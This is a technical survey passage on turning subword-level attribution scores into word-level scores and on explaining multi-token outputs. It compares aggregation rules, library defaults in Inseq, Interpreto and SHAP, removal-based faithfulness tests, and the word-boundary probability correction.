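Published papers differ in how they combine the scores. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) uses the maximum. It compares the words that people mark as important with the words that attribution methods pick out, in movie reviews and common-sense questions. For the gradient methods, it scores each token by the L2 norm of its vector and gives a two-piece word the larger of its two scores. Norms are never negative, so the maximum and the signed maximum are the same here, and opposing pieces can't cancel. The rule suits the paper's purpose of selecting a list of top words, but it can't show whether a word supported the label.

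Their main finding also limits how much human highlights can help in choosing a rule. On the movie reviews, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 between integrated gradients and the annotators. It varied with the instructions the annotators received, while the model and the scores stayed the same. A rule that appears to match human judgement better may do so only for one set of instructions.

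In one paper, Zafar and colleagues summed token scores to get a sentence's score, citing completeness, but averaged the scores of a word's pieces to get the word's score. Their example is "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ai", "lm" and "ents". The word's score is a third of what its three pieces add to the sentence's score. They say they merged the pieces to spare participants in a user study the complexity of subword tokens, but don't explain why they chose the mean. That choice may have affected what the participants saw. The study highlighted the highest-scoring words until they covered 10% of the text, and averaging would have made a split word with one influential piece less likely to be highlighted.

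*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) scores passages of background text supplied to a model. For one of its four attribution methods, it adds up only the positive token scores in each passage. No passage can then get a negative score, which makes it easier to convert scores into shares. However, the sum includes random fluctuations above zero and leaves out those below, so a longer passage or word gains credit even if its tokens had no effect on balance. The passages in the study came from chunks of up to 500 tokens, which limits the differences in length. Words can differ in length by a factor of six, so the rule is a worse fit for them.

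### Options in Inseq and Interpreto

Many analysts will use their library's default aggregation rule. Inseq, a toolkit for explaining models that generate text, handles the two reductions separately. For the first, its class documentation gives the default as the mean in one place and the sum in another, while the code uses the mean unless other settings override it. The code also normalizes the scores by default, so they no longer add up to the change in the output. Analysts who need completeness should request the sum and turn off normalization.

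By default, Inseq combines the scores of pieces and longer spans by taking the signed maximum. In the documentation's example, scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. Their sum would be −0.3. The signed maximum and the sum can also have opposite signs, as with scores of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, where the signed maximum is 0.5 and the sum is −0.1.

The toolkit finds word boundaries by looking for a marker character, by default SentencePiece's "▁". GPT-2's tokenizer uses "Ġ" instead, and BERT's puts "##" on the pieces that continue a word, so the analyst has to change the setting for those models. If no token in the text contains the marker, the toolkit logs a warning and merges nothing. A user who misses the warning could then present token scores as word scores.

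Punctuation causes a less visible error. With the default marker, any token that doesn't begin with "▁" is merged into the word before it, and this usually includes commas and exclamation marks because no space precedes them. Inseq's *Attributing Multilingual MT Models*, a short guide to explaining translation models, uses an input that ends in "very flexible!". The merged unit would be "flexible!", and under the signed maximum its score could come entirely from the exclamation mark. Printing the merged units before reading their scores catches this.

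*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer library of the same name for models in the Hugging Face format. According to its general documentation page, *API*, the library can give results for tokens, words or sentences. For gradient-based methods, it computes token scores first and then combines them by mean, maximum, minimum, sum or signed maximum. The minimum is the score of the piece that counted most against the output. The library has no option for using the first or last piece's score, but a user can extract either from the token scores. Methods that alter the input can treat a whole word as one unit from the start, so they need no aggregation rule.

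The library's documentation is inconsistent about the defaults. According to Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients*, the method returns word scores, averages the scores of a word's pieces and multiplies gradients by inputs. The general page says that gradient methods don't multiply by the inputs by default. This matters because integrated gradients without the multiplication is just an average gradient and has no completeness property. The code comments in Jourdan and Poché's *Interpreto attribution tutorial* differ again, giving the default level as single tokens in one example and as all tokens, including special ones, in another.

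These pages may describe different releases, so it is best to check the installed version's defaults with Python's built-in help function. It is safer still to set the level, the aggregation rule, the multiplication and the number of integration steps explicitly, and to report them with the results. The default number of steps on the integrated-gradients page is 10, whereas Zafar and colleagues used 300.

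### When to leave the pieces visible

Some pieces have a meaning of their own, which a single score for the whole word would hide. Negative prefixes and suffixes are the clearest case in English. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) studied how language models handle words such as "uninteresting" and "effortless". They used Inseq to apply integrated gradients to Flan-T5-xxl, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, as it classified single words as positive, negative or neutral. In words that had a positive or neutral root but that the model classified as negative, the negative affixes had high scores.

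This fits the model's tendency to mislabel neutral words with a negative affix as negative, and the scores suggest that the affix itself was responsible. If Truong and colleagues had merged the pieces with Inseq's default rule, a word would often have received its prefix's score, with no indication that the score came from the prefix. If they had summed the scores, the prefix's contribution would have been indistinguishable from the root's.

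However, the evidence is thin because it consists of heat maps for selected examples, with no count of how often the pattern occurs. When the same model had to decide whether a word contained a negation, Truong and colleagues found no clear pattern in the scores, even though negative affixes should have been at least as relevant to that task.

Showing the pieces also helps only if the tokenizer has split the word in a meaningful place. T5's tokenizer keeps "anti" whole in "anticlinal", a term from geology, but GPT-2's produces "antic", "l" and "inal". A reader who saw a high score on "antic" would learn nothing about negation and might think of the unrelated word "antic". Across about 2,000 English words with a negative affix, T5's tokenizer kept the affix as a separate token in 75% of cases, GPT-4's in 67% and BERT's in 52%.

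A piece can also look like a prefix without being one. T5's tokenizer begins "unidirectional" with "un", which doesn't mean "not" here. Truong and colleagues tested Flan-T5 on 330 such words, and it correctly classified them as containing no negation 96% of the time. The model must therefore use the rest of the word to interpret the piece, and a reader who sees "un" highlighted should do the same.

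The case for separate scores is stronger in languages that build words from long chains of suffixes. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example "gelmeyecekti", which means roughly "was not going to come". Its pieces are "gel" (come), "me" (not), "yecek" (future) and "ti" (past). A single score for this word is comparable to a single score for an English clause. If "gel" and "me" pushed the output in opposite directions, the sum would hide the negation, just as it hid the suffix of "fearless".

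Turkish words also show why the best unit may lie between the token and the word. One of Altinok's examples of a poor split is "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books") cut into "ki", "tap", "lar", "ımız" and "da". The last three are suffixes, for the plural, "our" and "in", but "ki" and "tap" are fragments of "kitap", the word for "book". An analyst could add the scores of those two fragments and leave the suffixes separate. Summing works well here because the four resulting scores add up to the same word total as the original five. With means, the word's score would depend on how the pieces were grouped first.

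Aggregation can't separate the scores of morphemes that share a token. In "koşuyordum" ("I was running"), the suffix "du" marks the past tense and "m" marks the first person. If the tokenizer produces "dum" as one token, integrated gradients gives it one score, which no aggregation rule can divide between tense and person.

### How people read highlighted words

Readers usually see attribution scores as a heat map or highlighted words, and highlighting can make people worse at classifying a text. Zafar and colleagues asked paid online workers to classify texts with no highlights, with the most important words highlighted, or with the most important sentences highlighted. In both highlighted conditions, the highlights covered about 10% of the text. For movie reviews, accuracy was 87% without highlights, 80% with highlighted words and 84% with highlighted sentences. The differences among the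 three groups were statistically significant, but the difference between words and sentences was not after correction for multiple tests.

In the second, harder task, workers judged whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral. They were right 62% of the time without highlights, 61% with highlighted words and 65% with highlighted sentences, but none of these differences was significant. Workers who saw highlighted words took longer, about 3,130 seconds against 2,290 without highlights and 2,050 with highlighted sentences, though times varied widely within each group. Zafar and colleagues suggest that scattered words are harder to take in than continuous text because they lack context.

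That explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured whether highlights helped people find the correct label, not whether they understood the scores. A worker could classify a review correctly while believing that a highlighted word supported the label when it had counted against it. The study also can't help anyone choose an aggregation rule, because everyone in the word condition saw scores that the researchers had merged by taking the mean, and no group saw sums, maxima or separate pieces.

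## Removing whole words, and testing word scores by removal

An analyst can avoid choosing an aggregation rule by removing the whole word from the text and recording how the output changes. Perturbation methods like this one run the model on altered copies of the input and use the outputs to work out how much each unit mattered. The unit can be anything the analyst can remove. Gradient methods always start with one score per token, so the analyst has to merge the scores afterwards.

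With integrated gradients, adding up the scores of a word's pieces gives the same result as scoring the pieces together as one block. This isn't guaranteed for perturbation methods, where the sum can differ from the score of the whole word.

### Making the word the unit

Let $N$ be the set of $M$ units in a text, and let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when the text keeps only the units in $S$. Leave-one-out, the simplest perturbation method, scores unit $i$ by how far that probability drops when the unit alone is missing:

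$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This takes $M + 1$ runs of the model. LIME samples many subsets instead and fits a linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which units $S$ contains. Subsets close to the full text get more weight, and each unit's coefficient is its score. KernelSHAP fits a regression of the same kind with the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)},$$

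which make the coefficients equal to Shapley values when the regression covers every subset. To get a unit's Shapley value, start from an empty text, add the units one at a time, and average the unit's effect on the output over all possible orders. Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so they have the completeness property. Leave-one-out scores generally don't.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applied all three methods to decision models, a recent type of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The models had three incompatible vocabularies, so Delaunay scored words, which are the same for every model.

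Using words instead of tokens also reduces the computation. Delaunay allowed 512 subsets per input, enough to cover every subset of nine units, so a nine-word sentence gets exact Shapley values. If the tokenizer splits three of those words into three pieces each, the sentence has 15 tokens, which form 32,768 subsets, and a sample of 512 covers less than 2% of them. The sampling error is not negligible. On ten inputs with a multiple-choice question, KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 subsets had an average correlation of only 0.84 with its rankings from 1,024.

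### Why grouping first changes the answer

Suppose a word has two pieces, $a$ and $b$, the text contains one other word, $c$, and the output is either 0 or 1. If the output is 1 only when all three tokens are present, the split word gets 2/3 when its pieces' scores are summed and 1/2 when it is treated as one unit, as in the three-token product in the previous section. This is because whichever unit comes last completes the set and gets the credit.

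Splitting a word can also reduce its credit. Suppose the output is 1 when the text contains either the whole split word or $c$. When the pieces are scored separately, $c$ gets the credit unless it comes last, because only then are $a$ and $b$ both present before it. The split word therefore gets 1/3, again compared with 1/2 when it is one unit. The table adds two cases in which either piece is enough by itself, and gives the split word's leave-one-out score in all four cases.

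| The output is 1 when the text contains | Shapley, pieces summed | Shapley, word as unit | Leave-one-out, pieces summed | Leave-one-out, word as unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ and $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| ($a$ and $b$) or $c$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ($a$ or $b$) and $c$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ or $b$ or $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The two words play equal parts in every row, but the summed Shapley values never show it. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains the mismatch by breaking the output into interaction effects. Write $\varepsilon_T$ for the effect that appears only when all the units in a set $T$ are present together. Shapley values divide each such effect equally among the members of $T$. If the units are words, the effect is divided equally among the words that $T$ touches, however many pieces each has in it. For a word with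 the set of pieces $B$, the two results are

$$\sum_{i \in B} \phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{|T \cap B|}{|T|}\, \varepsilon_T, \qquad \phi_B = \sum_{T:\, T \cap B \neq \varnothing} \frac{\varepsilon_T}{g(T)},$$

where $g(T)$ is the number of words with at least one piece in $T$. The two agree on effects inside a single word and on effects that involve one piece from each of several words. They can differ only when an effect spans several words and includes more than one piece of at least one of them.

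Effects of that kind are probably common for split words, since models tend to combine a word's pieces before relating the word to the rest of the text. If "unbelievably" matters only together with "dull", the effect involves the three pieces of "unbelievably" and the single piece "dull". Summing the scores of the pieces then gives "unbelievably" 3/4 of the credit and "dull" 1/4.

Both calculations are correct for the units they start from. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that, once the groups are fixed, only one way of dividing the total among them satisfies four conditions: linearity, a score of zero for a group that changes nothing, equal scores for interchangeable groups, and scores that add up to the total. Summing the pieces' scores satisfies these conditions for pieces but can break the equal-scores condition for words, as it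 does in the table. *groupShapley* (2021) finds no reason to prefer the sum, which also takes longer to compute. That seems right for claims about words. Summing is still useful when the analyst also wants to show the pieces' scores and needs the word scores to agree with them.

Researchers still sum token scores, however. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) runs SHAP on subword tokens, adds the scores of all tokens that overlap a word, and labels the word unsafe if the total passes a threshold. The threshold is the same for every word, so how a word is split into tokens could by itself change its label. If a token covered parts of two words, its score would also be counted twice, once for each word.

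Summing leave-one-out scores gives larger discrepancies. If a model's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 whether one piece of a two-piece word is removed or both are, each piece scores 0.7 and the sum is 1.4, which is more than any probability can fall. If either "Catal" or "onia" is enough for a model to recognize Catalonia, removing just one changes nothing, so the scores sum to zero even if the answer depends entirely on the word. Removing the whole word gives the right figure in both cases.

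Grouping solves this problem only within a word. Delaunay told a model to classify a medical note as needing immediate care if it contained either of two code words, then checked whether each method ranked those words highest. When both words were present, 64% of leave-one-out's top two words were code words, compared with 98% for KernelSHAP. Leave-one-out had the same problem in ordinary text. In a note about a patient with facial droop and slurred speech, a model gave a probability of 0.987 that the case was an emergency. Removing any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01, and "glasses", from a remark about reading glasses, ranked third.

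### How the SHAP library groups tokens

The SHAP library, the most widely known implementation of these ideas, doesn't treat words as units by default. According to its documentation, the text masker hides tokens as the model's tokenizer defines them. The masker also builds a tree that merges neighbouring tokens into ever larger groups, and the partition explainer uses that tree unless the user supplies another.

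The explainer computes Owen values, which *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) describes as an extension of Shapley values to games with coalitions fixed in advance. It starts at the top of the tree, where the text divides into two branches. Each branch gets the average of its effect with the other branch hidden and its effect with the other branch shown. The explainer then divides each branch's credit in the same way, down to single tokens. According to the SHAP documentation, a group gets the credit it would have had "if treated as a group". Adding the scores of a word's pieces is therefore sound here if the pieces form their own branch.

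If they don't, the result changes. Suppose the output requires $a$, $b$ and $c$. A tree that joins $a$ to $b$ first gives the split word 1/2. A tree that joins $b$ to $c$ first gives $a$ 1/2 and $b$ and $c$ 1/4 each, so the split word gets 3/4. The documentation doesn't guarantee that a word's pieces will merge first, so an analyst should print the tree for a few texts that contain split words. It is safest to supply a tree in which every word is a branch. Even then, the scores will usually differ from word-level Shapley values, because the tree also groups words into phrases.

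A limit on the number of model runs can bring back the bias towards words with many pieces. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a developer's debugging notes on versions 0.39 and 0.40, reports that the explainer spreads each group's remaining credit evenly over its tokens if it reaches the limit before dividing all the credit. If "unbelievably" and "dull" were left in one undivided group, "unbelievably" would get three quarters of that remainder because it has three pieces and "dull" has one.

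In a likely example of this spreading from the notes, the library gave "great" and "movie" the same score, 3.89, in the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", and gave all six tokens from "if" to the full stop −0.17. A reader could take the equal scores for a finding about the model. Raising the limit (`max_evals`) shows whether they persist. SHAP's text plot won't help with this, because clicking on a stretch of text shows only the sum of its tokens' values.

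### Deletion, placeholders and leftover fragments

The analyst also has to decide what to leave in place of a removed word. Deleting the word adds no foreign symbols to the text, but it shifts every later word and can make the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions intact, but most current language models, unlike models such as BERT, are not trained with mask tokens. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) uses padding tokens, which normally fill the unused space in a batch of texts, and describes this as common practice.

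Delaunay's results show how much a placeholder can disturb a model that hasn't learned it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting the words the best method ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.664 on average, while masking them lowered it by 0.598. With words ranked at random, deletion lowered it by 0.195 and masking by 0.297. The masks therefore disturbed the model even where they covered unimportant words, and they narrowed the gap between a good ranking and a random one from 0.469 to 0.301.

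When a word is split, you also have to choose how many placeholders replace it. Three masks in place of "unbelievably" preserve information about the word's length that a single mask would remove. SHAP's masker can be set to collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single mask. If the tokenizer has no mask token, the masker inserts "..." instead.

Removing only one piece causes a different problem, because the rest may spell another word. Without "un", "unbelievably" becomes "believably", and without "less", "fearless" becomes "fear". The score of "less" then measures the effect of replacing "fearless" with "fear", not what the suffix contributed to an otherwise unchanged text. Models do respond to words inside other words. In one of Delaunay's tests, a rule applied only if a note contained the code word "velvet", and the note contained "velvetwood" instead. Models handled such cases correctly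 only about 30% of the time, but handled unrelated decoys and near-synonyms such as "satin" correctly at least 91% of the time. If a tokenizer split "velvetwood" after "velvet", deleting the second piece would create the code word itself.

The software determines which tokens the model receives after such a removal. SHAP's masker returns a string by default, which the tokenizer then splits again, so the remaining "believably" may not be split into "belie" and "vably". Deleting the token from the list of IDs keeps the other pieces unchanged, but the tokenizer might never produce that sequence, and models sometimes fail to reassemble words from unusual splits. Either way, a piece's score combines the effect of losing that piece with the effects of altering the word. Removing the whole word avoids both problems, although the sentence around it may still be unnatural.

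### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Removal can also test scores that came from another method, such as summed integrated gradients. The usual tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually drives the output. Rank the units of a text $x$ by score, and let $p$ be the model's probability for its original answer. Comprehensiveness is the fall in $p$ after removing the top $k$ units, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

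$$\text{Comp}_k = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{Suff}_k = p(x) - p(x_{k}),$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the text without its top $k$ units and $x_k$ is the text with only those units. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency can even be negative. On medical notes in Delaunay's study, the top words alone sometimes made a model more confident than the full note did, because the rest of the note had been holding it back.

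Since the result depends on $k$, researchers usually average it over several values of $k$. This average is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". Zaman and Belinkov use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of units, as does Delaunay. Delaunay rounds each number of units up and drops duplicates, so a 12-word sentence is tested at 1, 2, 3 and 6 words. If two of those words have three pieces each and the rest have one, the sentence has 16 tokens, and the same percentages give 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.

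Removing the top token and removing the top word are different tests, even when the rankings come from the same scores. Removing the top token may take out one piece of a word and leave the others, with the problems that leftover fragments cause. Removing the top word takes out all of its pieces, including any that scored low or negative. A paper that reports AOPC should therefore name the unit removed. Zaman and Belinkov call the removed units "tokens" in one sentence and "words" in another, so it is unclear which they removed.

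Testing by removing whole words also tends to favour some aggregation rules over others. With unsigned scores, the sum ranks words with many pieces higher than the mean does. Removing the top three words may then delete seven tokens under the sum but three under the mean, and deleting more text usually does more damage. The sum would score higher on comprehensiveness even if its ranking were no more faithful. For a fairer comparison, the analyst can remove whole words under each rule until the same number of tokens has been deleted, or compare each rule with random sets of words that have the same numbers of pieces.

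Removal tests also favor methods that are themselves based on removal. KernelSHAP with deletion derives its scores from shortened texts, and a deletion test then evaluates those scores on more shortened texts. Gradient methods don't have this advantage. Zaman and Belinkov object that strange text can lower a model's confidence by itself, a weakness that all removal tests share. Comparison with a random ranking helps, since random removal also makes texts strange, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because two rankings can delete the same amount of text and leave sentences that are broken to different degrees.

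### Word and subword units compared

Delaunay is one of the few researchers to have run the same removal test with both words and tokens. The experiment used 100 inputs (60 sentence pairs and 40 medical notes) and a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters. It compared leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP, a log-odds version of KernelSHAP, and a random ranking. Delaunay scored and removed words in one condition and tokens from the model's own tokenizer in the other.

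Delaunay reports that all five rankings stayed within 0.03 AOPC between the two conditions and concludes that grouping by word preserves faithfulness. The published figures mostly support the first claim. Comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.020 for the four attribution methods. On one version of the medical task, however, it rose by 0.045 for the random ranking, from 0.056 to 0.101, and LIME's sufficiency changed by 0.037.

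Removing random tokens did more damage than removing random words on both tasks and with both types of question. This is probably because random tokens break up words that whole-word removal would have left intact, though Delaunay didn't test this. If so, the two sets of AOPC values have different baselines. A comprehensiveness of 0.45 on the medical notes is slightly less impressive for tokens than for words, because removing random tokens already does more damage.

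The experiment is reasonable evidence that an analyst who scores whole words by removal loses little on average. It doesn't test summing subword scores, averaging them or taking their maximum, because Delaunay used each condition's own units throughout and never combined subword scores into word scores.

An average of this kind also can't show that a method works for split words. Most words in ordinary English text are single tokens, and for those the two conditions remove the same thing. Suppose comprehensiveness is 0.60 on texts whose most important words are whole, and a bad rule lowers it from 0.60 to 0.40 on texts whose most important words are split. If one text in ten has split words as its most important words, the overall average is 0.58. The score would fall by a third on those texts, but the average would fall by only 0.02, the same size as the largest change Delaunay found for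 an attribution method. Gains on some split words could also cancel losses on others.

A test of an aggregation rule should therefore use only texts where the choice of rule changes the ranking. In the review containing "unbelievably dull", the sum ranked "unbelievably" first and the mean ranked "dull" first. An analyst could collect many such texts, remove each rule's top word in turn, and compare how much the probability falls, using the removal of random words with the same number of pieces as a control. If the rest of a review is just as negative, removing either word will change almost nothing, and the analyst would have to remove them together with other words to see any difference.

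## Explaining an output word that spans several tokens

The examples so far mostly explain the probability of a label, which is a single number. When a model writes its answer freely, the answer may consist of several tokens. A model that writes "Catalonia" as "Catal" and "onia" first predicts "Catal" from the prompt, then "onia" from the prompt and "Catal". An attribution method explains one number, and the easiest to get is the probability of the first token.

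### What the first token leaves out

An explanation of the first token covers only a prefix, which several words or names may share. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked the model OLMo-3-7B which university various people had attended, and recorded only the first token of each answer. For 54 of the 91 people, that token was "University". Attribution scores for "University" might show why the model began a name with that word, but not why it continued with "of Chicago" instead of "of Oxford".

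*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a test built from pairs of concepts that share a first token. Any method that represents a concept by its first token alone gives both concepts the same score, so it can't tell them apart. The two larger models in the test had 37 such pairs each.

Explaining the first token is enough when it almost determines the rest of the word. If "onia" is almost certain after "Catal", with or without the prompt tokens under study, then those prompt tokens can only have affected the choice of "Catal". An analyst can check this by looking at the later tokens' probabilities under both the real prompt and the baseline.

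### Adding the log-probabilities

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ the tokens of the output word. By the chain rule of probability, the model produces the whole sequence with probability

$$P(y_{1:K} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the word's earlier tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y_{1:K} \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

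The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the word's log-probability is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. The same holds for integrated gradients. If $s_i^{(k)}$ is the score of prompt token $i$ for output token $k$, then the score of prompt token $i$ for the whole word is

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_i^{(k)}.$$

If $v$ is a sum of log-probabilities, summing Shapley values over output tokens is also exact, unlike summing them over an input word's pieces. Shapley values average differences of the form $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, and each difference is the sum of the differences for the separate tokens.

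The result holds only if every token's score uses the same baseline and only the prompt tokens receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this setting, where the generated text is fixed, from ordinary next-token attribution, where earlier output tokens also count as inputs. If "Catal" can receive credit for "onia", it will probably receive most of the credit, and the prompt will look less important than it was. With the output held fixed, the prompt's influence on "Catal" appears in the first term of the sum, and any further influence on "onia" appears in the second.

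Several recent methods explain this sum. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it as the target for gradient, perturbation and sampling methods, and *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) adds up integrated gradients over the tokens of a brand name to score individual neurons. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the log ratio of the response's probability with the token to its probability without it. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens and divides the resulting change in log-probability among them. The signed scores sum to that change, a property called completeness, and are measured in natural-log units, or nats. A prompt token with a score of 0.69 accounts for a doubling of the word's probability, because $e^{0.69} \approx 2$.

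An analyst who takes norms or absolute values has to sum the attributions over output tokens first. Otherwise, a prompt token's positive attribution for "Catal" and negative attribution for "onia" add up instead of offsetting each other.

### Averages and raw probabilities

Some researchers average the log-probabilities over the word's tokens instead of adding them. For a single word, this divides every prompt token's score by the number of tokens, $K$, and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice matters when comparing words with different numbers of tokens, because averaging favors words whose later tokens are predictable. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "unbelievably" probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, giving the word a probability of 0.09. The average log-probability corresponds to the cube root of 0.09, which is about 0.45. A one-token word with a probability of 0.3 would then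 appear less likely than "unbelievably", though it is more than three times as likely.

A plain gradient ranks the prompt tokens the same way whether we explain the word's probability $P$ or $\log P$, because the gradient of $P$ is the gradient of $\log P$ multiplied by $P$. With Shapley values or integrated gradients, the two rankings can differ, and scores for the separate token probabilities don't add up to a score for the word, as scores for their logarithms do.

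Suppose prompt token A raises the probability of an answer's first token from 0.1 to 0.5, and prompt token B raises the probability of the second token, given the first, from 0.2 to 0.8. Each prompt token affects only that one probability. Together they raise the word's probability from 0.02 to 0.40, and the Shapley values for this increase are 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B.

| Quantity explained | A | B | Total |
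|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the word | 1.61 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Probability of the word | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Probability of each token, scores added | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Adding scores for the token probabilities ranks B first and gives a total of 1.00, although the word's probability rose by only 0.38. The other two calculations are valid and both rank A first here, though their rankings can differ in other cases.

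A drawback of logarithms is that they give small probabilities a lot of weight, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets the same score as a rise from 0.1 to 1. The word's actual probability with and without the prompt tokens is therefore worth reporting, because it shows whether the word was ever a likely answer.

### When the tokens are only the start of a longer word

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes those tokens, which may exceed the probability that it writes the word. After the token "▁mark", for example, a model can end the word or continue it to "marker". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out that most recent work in psycholinguistics had missed this distinction. The distinction matters for tokenizers that mark the beginning of a word with a leading space, including those of the GPT models, Pythia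 and Mistral, because only the next token shows whether the word has ended.

Their correction multiplies by the probability of a word boundary. Let $B(\cdot)$ be the total probability, after a given text, of all the tokens that begin a new word or end the text. Then

$$P(\text{word} \mid x) = P(y_{1:K} \mid x)\,\frac{B(x, y_{1:K})}{B(x)}.$$

The numerator removes the cases in which the word continues, and the denominator does the same for the preceding word. If the context ends in "the", the model assigns some probability to extending "the" into a longer word, but the analyst wants to know what follows "the" as a complete word. Both totals come from next-token distributions that the model computes in the same pass, so the correction adds almost no computation.

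Pimentel and Meister illustrate the formula with "She saw the mark". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "▁mark" has a probability of 0.10 after "She saw the". The model then continues with "er" 60% of the time and ends the word 40% of the time. After "marker", it ends the word 95% of the time and otherwise produces a longer word, such as "markers". For simplicity, we assume the denominator is 1.

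| Word | Product of token probabilities | Probability that the word ends there | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mark" | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| "marker" | 0.060 | 0.95 | 0.057 |

Without the correction, "mark" looks more likely than "marker", and the two add up to 0.16. This is impossible, since everything that starts with "▁mark" has a combined probability of 0.10. With the correction, "marker" is more likely. The two add up to 0.097, and the remaining 0.003 belongs to the longer words.

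The correction can also reverse the sign of an attribution score. Suppose the earlier text mentions a whiteboard. Without the mention, "▁mark" would have a probability of 0.05 and would end the word 90% of the time, so the corrected probability of "mark" would be 0.045. The mention doubles the token's probability to 0.10, but the token now ends the word only 40% of the time, so the corrected probability falls to 0.040. The score of "whiteboard" for "mark" is therefore +0.69 before the correction and −0.12 after it. The uncorrected score is positive because the mention makes "marker", which starts with the same token, more likely.

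In logarithms, the correction adds one term and subtracts another:

$$\log P(\text{word} \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) + \log B(x, y_{1:K}) - \log B(x).$$

Attribution scores therefore still add term by term. In the example, the score of −0.12 is the sum of +0.69 for producing "▁mark" and −0.81 for stopping there. Reporting the two parts separately shows whether a prompt token affected the start of the word or its end.

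The set of boundary tokens depends on what counts as a word. If "mark" followed by a comma should count as "mark", the set must include tokens that begin with punctuation. Pimentel and Meister also give a separate formula for the first word of a text, which usually has no leading space. The ordinary denominator would be close to zero there, because the model gives little probability to tokens that begin with a space. The same problem may arise when a chat model's answer begins right after a formatting marker. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words mostly don't need the correction, though some treat a word before punctuation differently. The formula always covers a single spelling, so the probabilities of variants such as "Mark" have to be added separately.

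Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, independently reached the same formula. They use an extreme case to prove that uncorrected word probabilities can add up to more than 1. If a model assigns probability 1 to a token that begins a word, and then probability 1 to a token that extends it, both the short word and the long one get a probability of 1.

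Oh and Schuler also show that the error carries over to the next word. GPT-2 splits "matron" into "▁mat" and "ron", so in "I was a mat in France" the uncorrected probability of "mat" can't be lower than that of "matron", however odd "mat" is there. After "▁mat", the model gives "ron" a high probability, which leaves little for "▁in". Attribution scores for the low probability of "in" would therefore partly explain why the word was unlikely to end at "mat". The correction counts the probability of the space as part of the word before it. They expect the largest changes where a space is unlikely, such as at the end of a clause where the model predicts punctuation.

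The correction has had a modest effect on published results. Researchers often use a word's negative log-probability to predict how long people take to read it. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved these predictions. The improvement was significant for only a few models, but it was consistent across models on all four of their English datasets. Oh and Schuler found that the correction made predictions worse on two of the same datasets. They suggest that the two teams' different regression methods explain the disagreement. Reading times are a poor way to decide whether the correction is right, since people's reading speed need not follow a model's true word probabilities.

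### Comparing two words of different lengths

A contrastive explanation shows why a model produced one word, the target, instead of another, the foil. The two may have different numbers of tokens, and one may be a prefix of the other. *The Unheard Alternative* handles both cases in speech translation, where, for example, English "curious" becomes Italian "curioso" or "curiosa" depending on gender. The researchers masked random parts of the recording's spectrogram, a picture of its sound frequencies over time, and measured how the probabilities of the two forms changed. They computed these probabilities with Pimentel and Meister's correction and say they were the first to use it in feature attribution.

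A common contrastive score subtracts the fall in the foil's probability from the fall in the target's. This works badly when the target is far more likely. If the target has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, even a tenfold rise in the foil adds only 0.009 to the score. The researchers instead measured the change in the target's share of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{p(t)}{p(t) + p(f)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log p(t) - \log p(f))}}.$$

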